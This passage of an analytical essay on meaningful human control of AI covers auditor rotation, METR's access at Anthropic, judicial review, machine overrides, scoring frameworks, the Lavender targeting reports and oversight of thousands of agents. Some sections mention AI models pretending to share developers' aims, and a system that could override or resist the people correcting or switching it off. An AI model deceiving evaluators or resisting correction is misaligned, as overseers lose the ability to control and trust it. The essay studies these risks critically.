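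**Justiciability and accountability** let people challenge a decision in court or through an appeal. Supervisors might also be liable for negligence, as doctors already are. Laux expects this to help in all four areas, although people can use these rights only if they know how the supervision worked.

**Transparency** provides that information, so it also helps in all four areas. The public should be able to find out whether a human is really involved, whether supervisors use AI themselves and how well they performed in tests. Laux mentions chatbots that imitate the pauses and tics of human speech, and warns that companies have a motive to pretend a human is involved.

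Laux derived these effects from theory and did not measure them. He is more confident that the principles will improve supervisors' incentives than their competence. This is a serious limitation, because much of the evidence that supervisors fail concerns attention and judgement. Even an honest, independent auditor can miss a fault, and testing supervisors under the principle of justification is the most direct way to find out how often this happens.

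### Two conflicts between the principles

Suppose an AI system has ten serious faults every year. A new auditor finds four of them in her first year, seven in her second and eight in each later year. If the auditor changes every year, each one finds only four. A permanent auditor eventually finds eight a year, but she may come to depend on the client and report only five. Changing auditors every three years would reveal 19 faults per term, or just over six a year, provided each auditor stays honest for that long.

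The figures are invented, but they show why Laux recommends some rotation together with a minimum standard of expertise. An organisation could also replace a third of the audit team each year, so that experienced members can train the new ones. This wouldn't help much if the whole audit firm depended on the client's fees, because the new members would have the same reason to be lenient.

The other conflict concerns the number of reviewers, as in the AI Act's two-person rule for face-recognition matches. When the Act was still a draft, Laux found no stated reason for requiring two people. He thought the rule made sense as a protection against bad motives. But he argued that if lawmakers wanted better judgement, they should add a third person, because two are too few to benefit from combining their opinions.

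Suppose each officer judges a match correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two officers will both be right 64 per cent of the time, both be wrong 4 per cent, and disagree 32 per cent. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they will be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one officer alone. Three officers who take a majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time.

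But the law requires both officers to confirm a match before anyone may act on it, instead of having them vote. On the same figures, they would wrongly confirm 4 per cent of false matches, compared with 20 per cent for one officer, and would fail to confirm 36 per cent of true matches. The rule therefore protects innocent people while letting more suspects go, which is reasonable if wrongly stopping someone is the worse mistake. It also means that an officer needs a partner to frame someone but can protect a friend alone.

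### Outside evaluators, an accord and an audit law

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given company computers and office space to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data or legally privileged information, and they normally cannot see the models' architecture.

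CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

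METR's right to publish and to dispute redactions satisfies much of the principle of transparency, and the arrangement goes some way towards justification. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to share its developers' aims. Testing the evaluators, perhaps by planting a known fault to see whether they find it, would give better evidence of that expertise.

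The arrangement does less to secure the reviewers' independence. Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially, but it chooses them. It compares the scheme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas the powers Anthropic has described for METR are to investigate and publish.

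Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks also get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. He thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is one vendor's opinion, but it identifies a real limit on what METR can promise. The six evaluators can check one another, but they all come from the same organisation. Clubic adds that even METR colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, which protects secrets but prevents those colleagues from catching the team's mistakes.

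On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A committee that can question the managers separates powers within the business, as Braithwaite proposed. But the accord is weak on justiciability, because a company that breaks it has not broken a law, and the people the company harms cannot go to court to enforce it.

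Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. A legal duty matters most when an audit is going badly, because the company cannot simply cancel it. But the requirement alone does not ensure that the auditor changes from time to time or sees enough to find problems. The best arrangement would probably combine a legal duty with access like METR's, and have someone other than the company choose the auditor.

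### Judicial review of automated decisions

Someone who loses a benefit because of an algorithm usually cannot wait for next year's audit. Katyal (2022) argues in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should review automated decisions, and that independent, court-like bodies should do so where a lawsuit is too difficult.

Katyal starts from a long-standing problem in American constitutional law, which is when courts should overrule elected legislatures. Courts usually defer to them, but in 1938 the Supreme Court suggested reviewing laws more strictly where prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" distorts the political process. The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed this idea in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*, arguing that judges should intervene when those in power block political change or when a majority persistently disregards a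 minority's interests.

Katyal sees a similar failure of representation in AI. Developers may train a system on data that includes too few members of a minority, or on records of past discrimination. The system then carries the majority's advantage into future decisions. Governments buy many of these systems from private companies that treat their methods as trade secrets, so the people affected may never discover the bias. Katyal therefore wants a reviewer who is institutionally separate from the system, as a court is from a legislature.

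A West Virginia case shows what courts can do. A company that worked for the state's Medicaid programme began using a secret algorithm to set benefits. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities had her funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer stay in her family home. The court agreed that this violated due process, because the company did not disclose the factors the algorithm used or give an individual reason for the result.

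A Houston school district used a private company's software to rate its teachers, and twelve of them lost their jobs with little explanation. Experts who had access to the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The court held that if a public agency bases such important decisions on secret algorithms that do not allow due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The case settled a few months later.

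Both cases support Katyal's argument about due process better than the argument about minorities. The claimants won because they could not understand or contest a decision, and did not have to prove discrimination. Katyal acknowledges that discrimination is hard to prove, since an algorithm can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Private companies can also often avoid the constitutional duties that bind a government. Judicial review is therefore most useful against public agencies that refuse to explain their decisions.

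Katyal also cites the GDPR's data protection impact assessments as an example of separate review. This is a weak example, because the organisation that decides how to use the data carries out the assessment itself. A court is much more independent, but it acts only after somebody has sued, and usually after the harm has begun.

### Machines that overrule their operators

Engineers can also protect against bad supervisors by building the check into the machine. Laux gives an example from aviation, where Airbus chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent a mistake, while Boeing chose "soft automation", which lets the pilot override the system. He concludes that nobody can say in the abstract whether humans should have the final word. Hard automation fits poorly with the AI Act's requirement that supervisors be able to override a system, but he thinks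 it could be acceptable for some steps, because the Act is also meant to promote safety.

In *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (April 2026), Martino Maggetti asks when an AI system should distrust people. A system distrusts an operator, in his sense, if it questions her instructions, seeks confirmation elsewhere or overrides her. He does not claim that AI has feelings. He explores the idea by imagining an AI system in two historical events.

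In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because five missiles were too few for a real attack and radar had not confirmed them. He broke procedure by classifying it, correctly, as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In Maggetti's version, an AI system with authority to respond treats its sensor data as reliable and begins a nuclear launch sequence.

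At Chernobyl in April 1986, the reactor crew withdrew most of the control rods and disabled two automatic shutdown circuits to finish a test. Maggetti imagines that the crew also had an AI system that could only give advice. In this scenario, the system repeatedly warns the crew, the supervising engineer tells them to silence it, and the reactor explodes.

Maggetti concludes from these cases that final authority should depend on which error would be worse. If a false alarm would be worse, as in a nuclear launch, people should decide. They should have independent evidence, see how uncertain the system is and have a guaranteed minimum time to think. If a missed danger would be worse, as in a reactor, the machine should be able to shut the process down even if the operators object.

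The two stories illustrate the rule but are not evidence for it. Maggetti asked three chatbots whether the stories were plausible, and they largely agreed with him, but the chatbots had probably learned from the usual accounts of both events. Chernobyl also shows that a safe override depends on how well its designers understand the machine. Investigators later found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase that reactor's power, so an automatic shutdown that came too late might have made things worse.

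In many systems, both kinds of error can also do great harm. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Maggetti accepts that regulators have to deal with both errors at once. It may be more useful to ask whether the machine's intervention leads to a safe state that people can reverse. Operators can restart a reactor that shut down unnecessarily, but nobody can undo a nuclear strike, and a plane can't stop in the air.

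An override can protect human control or remove it, depending largely on whose decision the machine carries out. Suppose a reactor shuts down when it reaches a pressure limit that engineers and a regulator set. The operators on duty lose some control, but the machine is carrying out a decision that other people made and can revise. This resembles the automated car that took the wheel back from Lucy when she failed to slow down for an obstruction.

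A system that learns for itself which people to distrust is a different matter. Nobody chose its standard, and it might apply that standard to its auditors or to the person trying to switch it off. Maggetti himself cites research in which AI systems deceived people or pretended to follow human aims. A system like that should not have general permission to overrule people it classifies as unreliable, because it could then resist correction.

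Maggetti also proposes that disabling an automatic shutdown should require two independent officials and an immediate notice to the regulator. This rule is safer than a shutdown that nobody can override, because it keeps people in charge while preventing one engineer from acting alone. But if the software has misread a sensor, both officials still have to discover the mistake and agree to intervene before the software does harm.

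## Turning the requirement into designs and measures

Before a reactor starts up, engineers can test whether two officials would notice a misread sensor in time by feeding false readings into a simulator and watching how they respond. Meaningful human control as a whole is harder to test because its two conditions, tracking and tracing, also depend on people's reasons and understanding, which no instrument measures. Researchers, many of them at Delft, have tried to break these conditions down into things that engineers can build and auditors can check.

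### Four properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that a system under such control should have.

1. **A moral domain.** The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", the kind of moral boundaries that could keep an automated car off lawns, and the AI stays within it. The idea extends the way car makers already define the roads and weather in which their automation can work.
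2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is steering while the software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is steering.
3. **Ability and authority.** People have enough of both to act on their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they are able to control.
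4. **Links to responsible people.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, an investigator can get from any outcome back to the decisions that led to it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that these links may require more than the original tracing condition does, but they want tracing to be inspectable.

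The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, arrived at the properties by brainstorming and did not test them on a working system. They think a system that completely lacks any one of the properties is not under meaningful human control. But having all four does not guarantee control, and a system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree.

### Checking a hiring system

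One of the paper's two cases is a program that screens job applicants, who record answers to set questions on video. The program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and willingness to learn. It was trained on interviews with the firm's current employees and on their annual evaluations. The employer sets a passing score, and the program lists those who reach it. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and hopes to make the workforce more diverse.

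Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest design methods for each property, but no pass-or-fail tests. An auditor could devise some for this case.

For the moral domain, the auditor would first ask for a document that states which jobs and traits the program may assess and whose reasons it must respect. The paper mentions the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' wish to decide how they present themselves. She could then submit interviews outside the domain, such as one for an unlisted job, and check that the program does not score them. She could also compare pass rates. If 40 per cent of men pass but only 24 per cent of women do, the employer has to explain the gap or stop using the program, because reducing discrimination was one of its stated reasons. A gap would not be surprising if the program learned from the employer's current staff.

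Whether the representations are compatible depends largely on what everyone means by competence. A manager may think of creativity as having new ideas, while the program has only learned which faces and voices went with good evaluations. The auditor could ask experienced interviewers to rate 100 recordings for creativity without seeing the program's scores, and compare their ratings with those scores. She could also show managers pairs of recordings and ask which one the program would score higher. If they do no better than chance, they don't know what they are relying on. Close agreement between the interviewers and the program would be less conclusive, because they might share a prejudice about how a creative person looks.

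The employer has plenty of authority, since it sets the passing score and decides whom to hire, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a manager who merely signs off the program's recommendations lacks the ability to use it. To test whether managers have that ability, the auditor could plant 20 wrong scores among 200 applicants, ten too high and ten too low, and let the managers work at their usual speed. They might catch three of the ten applicants who should have failed, but none of the ten who should have passed, because rejected applicants aren't on the list managers see. The firm would then have to give managers more time and show them some of the rejected applicants, or stop holding them responsible for mistakes they cannot find. Applicants also need some ability to influence how the program portrays them, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that they have hardly any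 without feedback.

To check the links, the auditor could pick a rejected applicant at random and ask who chose the training data, who set the passing score and who approved the program for this job. The firm should be able to answer from its records within a day or so. But a name in a log does not show that the person understood the decision they were making. If a manager wants to raise the passing score from 60 to 70, a better interface would show her how many of last year's applicants the change would have excluded, and from which groups, before asking her to confirm.

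As the paper describes it, the program explains nothing to anyone, so it would probably do worst on representations and ability, neither of which a stop button would improve.

### Mapping who can change what

An auditor also has to know which people to ask. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a way to find them. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, vehicles and healthcare, compared related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The other seven ask designers to:

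- distinguish people close to a system's operation, such as its user, from more distant ones, such as its regulator;
- treat the technology, its users and the surrounding institutions as one system;
- apply the concept both to new designs and to systems already in use;
- keep improving the technology and the people who control it;
- involve everyone with a stake in the system;
- settle how the person and the machine share control;
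- build in backups in case something fails.

The principle of backups is new to the theory, which had not required them before.

Calvert turns the principles into a diagram with three layers. The centre contains the technology, its user and, in some cases, a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and whatever else is in the system's surroundings. The outer layer contains government, regulators and society. Arrows show how each can influence the centre.

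Some arrows stand for learning during use, as when a driver gets used to a car or the software learns from past trips. Others stand for deliberate changes from outside, such as a software update or a training course. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) had already applied this distinction to three cases from practice.

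Suppose a city runs automated shuttles that brake late for cyclists. The remote supervisors see the near misses every day, but only the manufacturer can change the software, and it hears from the city once a year. The diagram would have no arrow from the supervisors to the designers. The shuttles would go on braking late even if every supervisor and designer could pass an individual test of competence.

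In earlier work on vehicles, Calvert and colleagues also scored tracing numerically by estimating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. The general framework has no comparable score for tracking. Calvert writes that people must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system, but leaves open how to build those reasons into the software. The diagram can therefore show who can influence the shuttle, but not whether the shuttle responds to the right reasons.

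Calvert also found no such framework in healthcare, and explains that a support system there always has a clear human controller. Cigna's doctors were also clearly in charge, so hospitals and insurers probably need the exercise as much as car makers do.

### Authority according to risk

Liu and Xu say meaningful human control requires that people understand the AI's decisions, can intervene in them, and remain traceably responsible for them. These three parts largely overlap with the properties of compatible representations, ability and authority, and links. Their main addition is a rule that sets the machine's authority according to the risk of the task. The machine may decide low-risk routine matters, such as data entry, by itself. In moderate-risk tasks, such as moderating online content, it may propose decisions under human supervision. In high-risk tasks, such as robotic surgery, it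 may only support a person who makes the final decision.

They also insist that the person's decision must take effect. If a doctor disagrees with a diagnosis, the program must let her change it, and the hospital must act on her version. An auditor can check this easily by entering a correction and following it through to the patient's record.

The rule is simpler to apply than the four properties, but taken literally it would forbid automatic shutdowns at nuclear reactors. It also barely addresses the quality of the final decision. A manager who signs off a hiring list in ten seconds has made the final decision, but she would fail the test with planted errors. The risk levels are most useful for deciding which systems should get the more expensive tests.

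### What drivers feel and what they can do

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to measure meaningful human control in actual driving. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, they analysed 103 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of its Full Self-Driving system. They drew up criteria for tracking and tracing and looked for evidence of each in the interviews. Tracking failed when the cars did not meet drivers' expectations of safety, for instance in bad weather or on poor roads. Tracing depended on how confident drivers were, which of the two systems they used, and whether they followed the safety instructions, which many did inconsistently.

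These drivers had used the systems in ordinary traffic, which is an advantage over hypothetical cases. But the researchers recruited them mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had admitted people to the test version partly based on their safety scores, so other drivers may well follow the instructions less carefully. The interviewers also did not ask about meaningful human control, because they collected the data for another purpose.

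George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared what drivers felt with what they did. In a driving simulator, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a car that kept to 50 kilometres an hour and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. They could only steer. In the shared-control mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In the traded-control mode, the automation steered until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then let her steer until she relaxed her grip.

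Each person drove four trips in each mode. On every trip the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Afterwards drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10. The researchers based most of the statements on the four properties but left out the moral domain because it was the same in both modes.

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and only one held. Drivers whose steering force conflicted more with the automation's felt less that the car understood them. Another link was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, with drivers who reacted more slowly feeling more in control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel that they have done more.

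The measurements of behaviour were more informative. Of eight predicted differences between the modes, four held. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, needed less force at the peak and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. A designer could use these results to choose between two steering systems. (The drivers also seemed to prefer shared control, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory.)

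The ratings could easily mislead an auditor. The automation followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt that it understood them were wrong. Drivers also rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues note that telling people they were responsible was apparently enough to produce these ratings, even if the system's flaws might have kept them from acting on that responsibility. A company could therefore score well on a responsibility questionnaire by training its supervisors to accept blame.

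The experiment was small, with young participants from one university, and George and colleagues offer it mainly as a trial of the method. They adapted the method from a study of people working with firefighting robots. It starts with a situation where the person and the machine have conflicting reasons. Researchers then choose the properties that matter in that situation, decide which feelings and behaviour to measure, run the test, and revise the measures if drivers' comments suggest better ones. On present evidence, an audit should rely on the behaviour and use the ratings to find out why people acted as they did.

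### Adding up a score

A regulator might prefer a single number, and Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose one for state-operated cyber weapons in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They score a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The last column of the table gives the scores a system needs in their main case.

| Dimension | Weight | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Minimum |
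|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before use | Documents cover its behaviour in all intended conditions | 0.85 |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state cannot see how it selects targets | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | No way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as anyone can see it | People have hours or more | 0.85 |
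| Audit | 0.10 | No log of individual actions survives | An outside body can review the logs | 0.85 |

A system that leaves no time to intervene but is perfect in every other respect scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90. The pass mark in the main case is 0.875, so the system passes on its total even though nobody could stop a harmful action in time.

Nayak and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They give the example of a system with a poor override that still reaches 0.88, and they require a check of each dimension as well as the total. A system with a time score of 0 fails that check because it needs 0.85. However, their proposed treaty wording mentions only the total, so a state could rely on it to claim that the system complied.

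Nayak and colleagues derive the minimums from an imaginary system that only just satisfies the law of war. For override, they set the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm at 15, which gives a minimum of 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. For the other dimensions, the minimum is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, which is 0.85 in the main case. The pass mark is the weighted total of these minimums, 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.875. If the targets are certain to be civilian, the pass mark rises to 0.98.

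It makes sense to require more control where civilians are at greater risk, but there is no obvious reason why an 85 per cent chance that a target is civilian should require a time score of exactly 0.85. The scale also doesn't specify how many minutes a score of 0.85 represents, because it defines only the two ends.

The sum also scores override and time separately, although an abort button is useless to someone who has no time to press it. If override counted only when there was time to use it, the system in the example would lose another 0.30 and drop to 0.60. The result also depends on the weights. If all five were 0.20, the system's total would be 0.80, which would fail because the pass mark would be about 0.87. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and say that no court has adopted the ratio of 15.

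Nayak and colleagues used three separate copies of a language model to score 12 cases and test whether the scoring rules were clear enough. The copies agreed closely with one another, but they failed the only system that the researchers had passed. The researchers had scored that system, a hypothetical one, at 0.91, while the copies gave it no more than 0.82. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that human experts would agree, and no human panel has tried the rules yet.

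The five dimensions are still a reasonable list of things to examine. An auditor would do better to publish the five scores separately and fail any system that misses a minimum. The total isn't needed for that decision, because any system that meets every minimum also reaches the pass mark.

### How much is enough?

Choosing minimum scores is also difficult. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think that deciding how much of each property is enough generally requires a thorough study of the particular situation. Regulators currently have little to guide them. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from industry, government and research complained about the lack of clear legal guidance on how to assess such control in vehicles. The experts agreed that drivers' control over today's partly automated cars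 is often not meaningful, and that manufacturers tend to overstate what the cars can do.

When the purpose of control is safety, a threshold can be based on the harm that control is meant to prevent. A hospital could decide how many missed tumours it will tolerate and use that number to work out how many planted errors its radiologists must catch. An employer has no similar way to calculate how much say applicants should have in how a program portrays them.

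Moral reasons are also hard to state as precisely as software requires. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call morally relevant elements non-quantifiable and expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred. Yet Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, maintains that a car needs some way to quantify human reasons in order to respond to them. Both have a point. A car behind a slow cyclist must either wait or cross a solid line to pass her with enough room. Its software will in effect weigh her comfort, the passenger's time and the traffic law, even if nobody has written the weights down. Writing down the weights does not make them correct, but it lets the cyclist's representatives see them and object. Suryana also regards meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, rather than a state that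 a design can finally reach.

That view suits systems that keep changing after approval. A driver who has learned when her car brakes late may be wrong after the next software update, even if the update makes the car safer on average. Last year's test of whether she could take over in time may no longer apply either. The workshop proposed certifying software updates as well as vehicles, and assessing drivers continually. A workable rule might require new tests with a sample of drivers whenever an update changes when the car brakes, steers or hands over control, since retesting every driver after every small correction would be impractical.

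The provider designs the controls, but the deployer chooses the people who use them. The maker of the hiring program might test it with trained managers who spend ten minutes on each applicant and catch 16 of 20 planted errors. A customer then gives its own managers one minute per applicant, and they catch three. Each firm can truthfully say that it did its part. The provider should therefore publish the conditions under which its test succeeded, including training, time per case and the number of cases a day, and the deployer should have to meet those conditions or run its own test. Tests can also help show whether the design is at fault, because the same managers will do much better with a different screen, or whether the deployer needs to provide more training, because trained managers will do much better than untrained ones with the same screen.

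European standards could make such tests routine. Under the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the oversight standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. The Commission cited the delay as a reason for its proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The oversight standard would be far more useful if it required providers to test people like those who will oversee the system and measure how many of its errors they catch in the time they will have on the job. A standard that required only a stop button and a manual would be easy to meet and would achieve little.

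## Control over systems too fast or too numerous to check

Managers who get ten minutes per applicant may catch most of a hiring program's errors, and an employer can provide that time by assigning more managers. Finding enough time is much harder when an army wants thousands of targets within weeks, or when a company runs more AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) than it has staff to watch them. In these cases, people still have the authority to say no, but they cannot examine most of what they approve.

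### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army was said to be using in Gaza. His investigation drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Meyer (2024) summarises their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

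According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), officers could adopt the system's list of targets without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male.

That check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. The sources also said the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were listed by mistake.

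One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for 50 officers. A large army could presumably have assigned 50 officers to the work, so if the accounts are accurate, the shortage of time was mostly the army's choice.

In its reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm.

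The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but not necessarily over how long officers spent on each examination. The reply does not include the length of an examination, and officers could complete a required independent examination in 20 seconds.

Some evidence counts against the army's description of Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology.

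Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used its tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems. The Guardian also published the story, in *Report reveals Israel used AI to identify thousands of alleged Hamas targets* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), but this is not independent confirmation because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper.

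The tool in the presentation learns from people whom the army already suspects. It finds features they share in surveillance data, then searches the rest of the population for them. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a book by the head of Unit 8200, suggests that these features could include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians who flee a bombardment also change phones and addresses. An officer would have to read the intelligence on a particular man to find out why he had done so.

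Officers reportedly set the score above which a person became a target. Whoever chose that threshold had far more influence than anyone who approved a single name, because lowering it by a few points could have added thousands of targets. Meyer also relays the claim that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If these accounts are right, senior officers had a great deal of control over the campaign, but nobody seriously checked each name, even though the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian.

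### Can more time restore an operator's judgement?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts that people can keep morally meaningful control over such systems at all. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a neutral tool that leaves its user's judgement unchanged. Software that presents targets on a screen influences what operators notice, how long they think and which actions seem reasonable to them.

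People can deliberate slowly about hard moral choices, but they handle routine events with quick, automatic reasoning that ignores doubts and missing evidence. Schwarz argues that fast computer systems encourage this quick reasoning, which adds to automation bias. Training and long experience might help, but frequent software updates can change a system before its operator has learned how it behaves.

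Operators also know too little about the system. Suppose a commander orders a strike that seems to single out people with darker skin. The operator probably knows something about the commander's background and prejudices, so she can judge whether to challenge him. If a program recommends the same strike, she may not know what data it learned from or that it is biased.

The last problem is speed. Schwarz argues that even systems which wait for approval create a sense of urgency, because they predict what will happen and recommend acting on it.

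She starts from Fischer and Ravizza, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did, but is much more pessimistic. She doubts that an operator's decision is really her own when software determines both the options and the pace. The Delft philosophers could reply that responsibility may instead trace to the person who set the threshold. That might settle who is to blame, but it would not help an operator judge whether a particular man should be killed.

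Schwarz also fears that people who approve killings in this way will gradually lose their ability to judge them. The Guardian's headline about Lavender included the words "The machine did it coldly", and if officers did feel that the machine had made killing easier, this would fit her concern. Many experiments support what she writes about automation bias, but she offers little direct evidence that moral skill declines over time. She still wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal concept, because she thinks it can secure a minimum of human involvement and counter the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

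### The case for trust in place of control

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) start from some of the same problems but recommend something quite different. They argue that insisting on meaningful human control is "no longer an adequate response" to the military use of AI.

Their main reason is that AI will influence every stage of command, long before anyone decides to fire. Software can filter the information that reaches a commander without showing what it left out. Balis and O'Neill therefore think the sharp line between AI that supports decisions and AI that makes them is an illusion. They ask whether a human who orders a strike based on data that algorithms selected and interpreted really exercises more agency than one who leaves the whole decision to the machine.

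They also argue that competition makes slow human checks hard to keep. Once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same, and missile and cyber defence already require faster responses than the best operators can give. Putting a person back into the process does not always help. After an American Patriot system shot down a friendly aircraft, people took back part of the decision, but a Patriot later shot down another friendly aircraft.

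Balis and O'Neill would focus on building the right amount of trust. They say commanders should know how far they can trust a system's purpose, data, process and results, and should learn to challenge the system as well as work with it. They think the hardest part is changing the organisation around commanders, including how armies train officers and design headquarters.

The paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with an obvious interest in armies adopting AI. It also assumes adoption and focuses on how to make it work, so it was unlikely to conclude that an army should do without a system.

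Its diagnosis still fits the reports about Lavender, where a human approved every target but the approval seems to have made little difference. But this is evidence only against a narrow version of meaningful human control, which requires only a person at the last step. Broader versions already include testing a system, limiting its purpose and training people to question it, so most of what Balis and O'Neill propose would be a way of achieving control. They also accept that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system.

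### Thirty thousand agents

Companies that use AI agents face a similar problem with much larger numbers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on one of its internal platforms.

If each agent needed one approval an hour and a reviewer took two minutes to decide, the agents would create 60,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 1,000 reviewers continuously. The approval rate and review time are assumptions, not Anthropic's practice. If the agents ran day and night and each reviewer worked 40 hours a week, the company would need 4,200 reviewers. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

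| Approvals per agent | Time for each | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 2 minutes | 42 |
| One an hour | 20 seconds | 167 |
| One an hour | 2 minutes | 1,000 |
| Ten an hour | 2 minutes | 10,000 |

A company could manage with 167 reviewers if they worked at the pace that officers reportedly used for Lavender. It could manage with 42 if each agent needed only one approval a day, but an agent can take many steps in a day, and nobody would see most of them. Distrust does little to help these reviewers, because one who is suspicious of every request but has no time to examine any can only approve them all or refuse them all.

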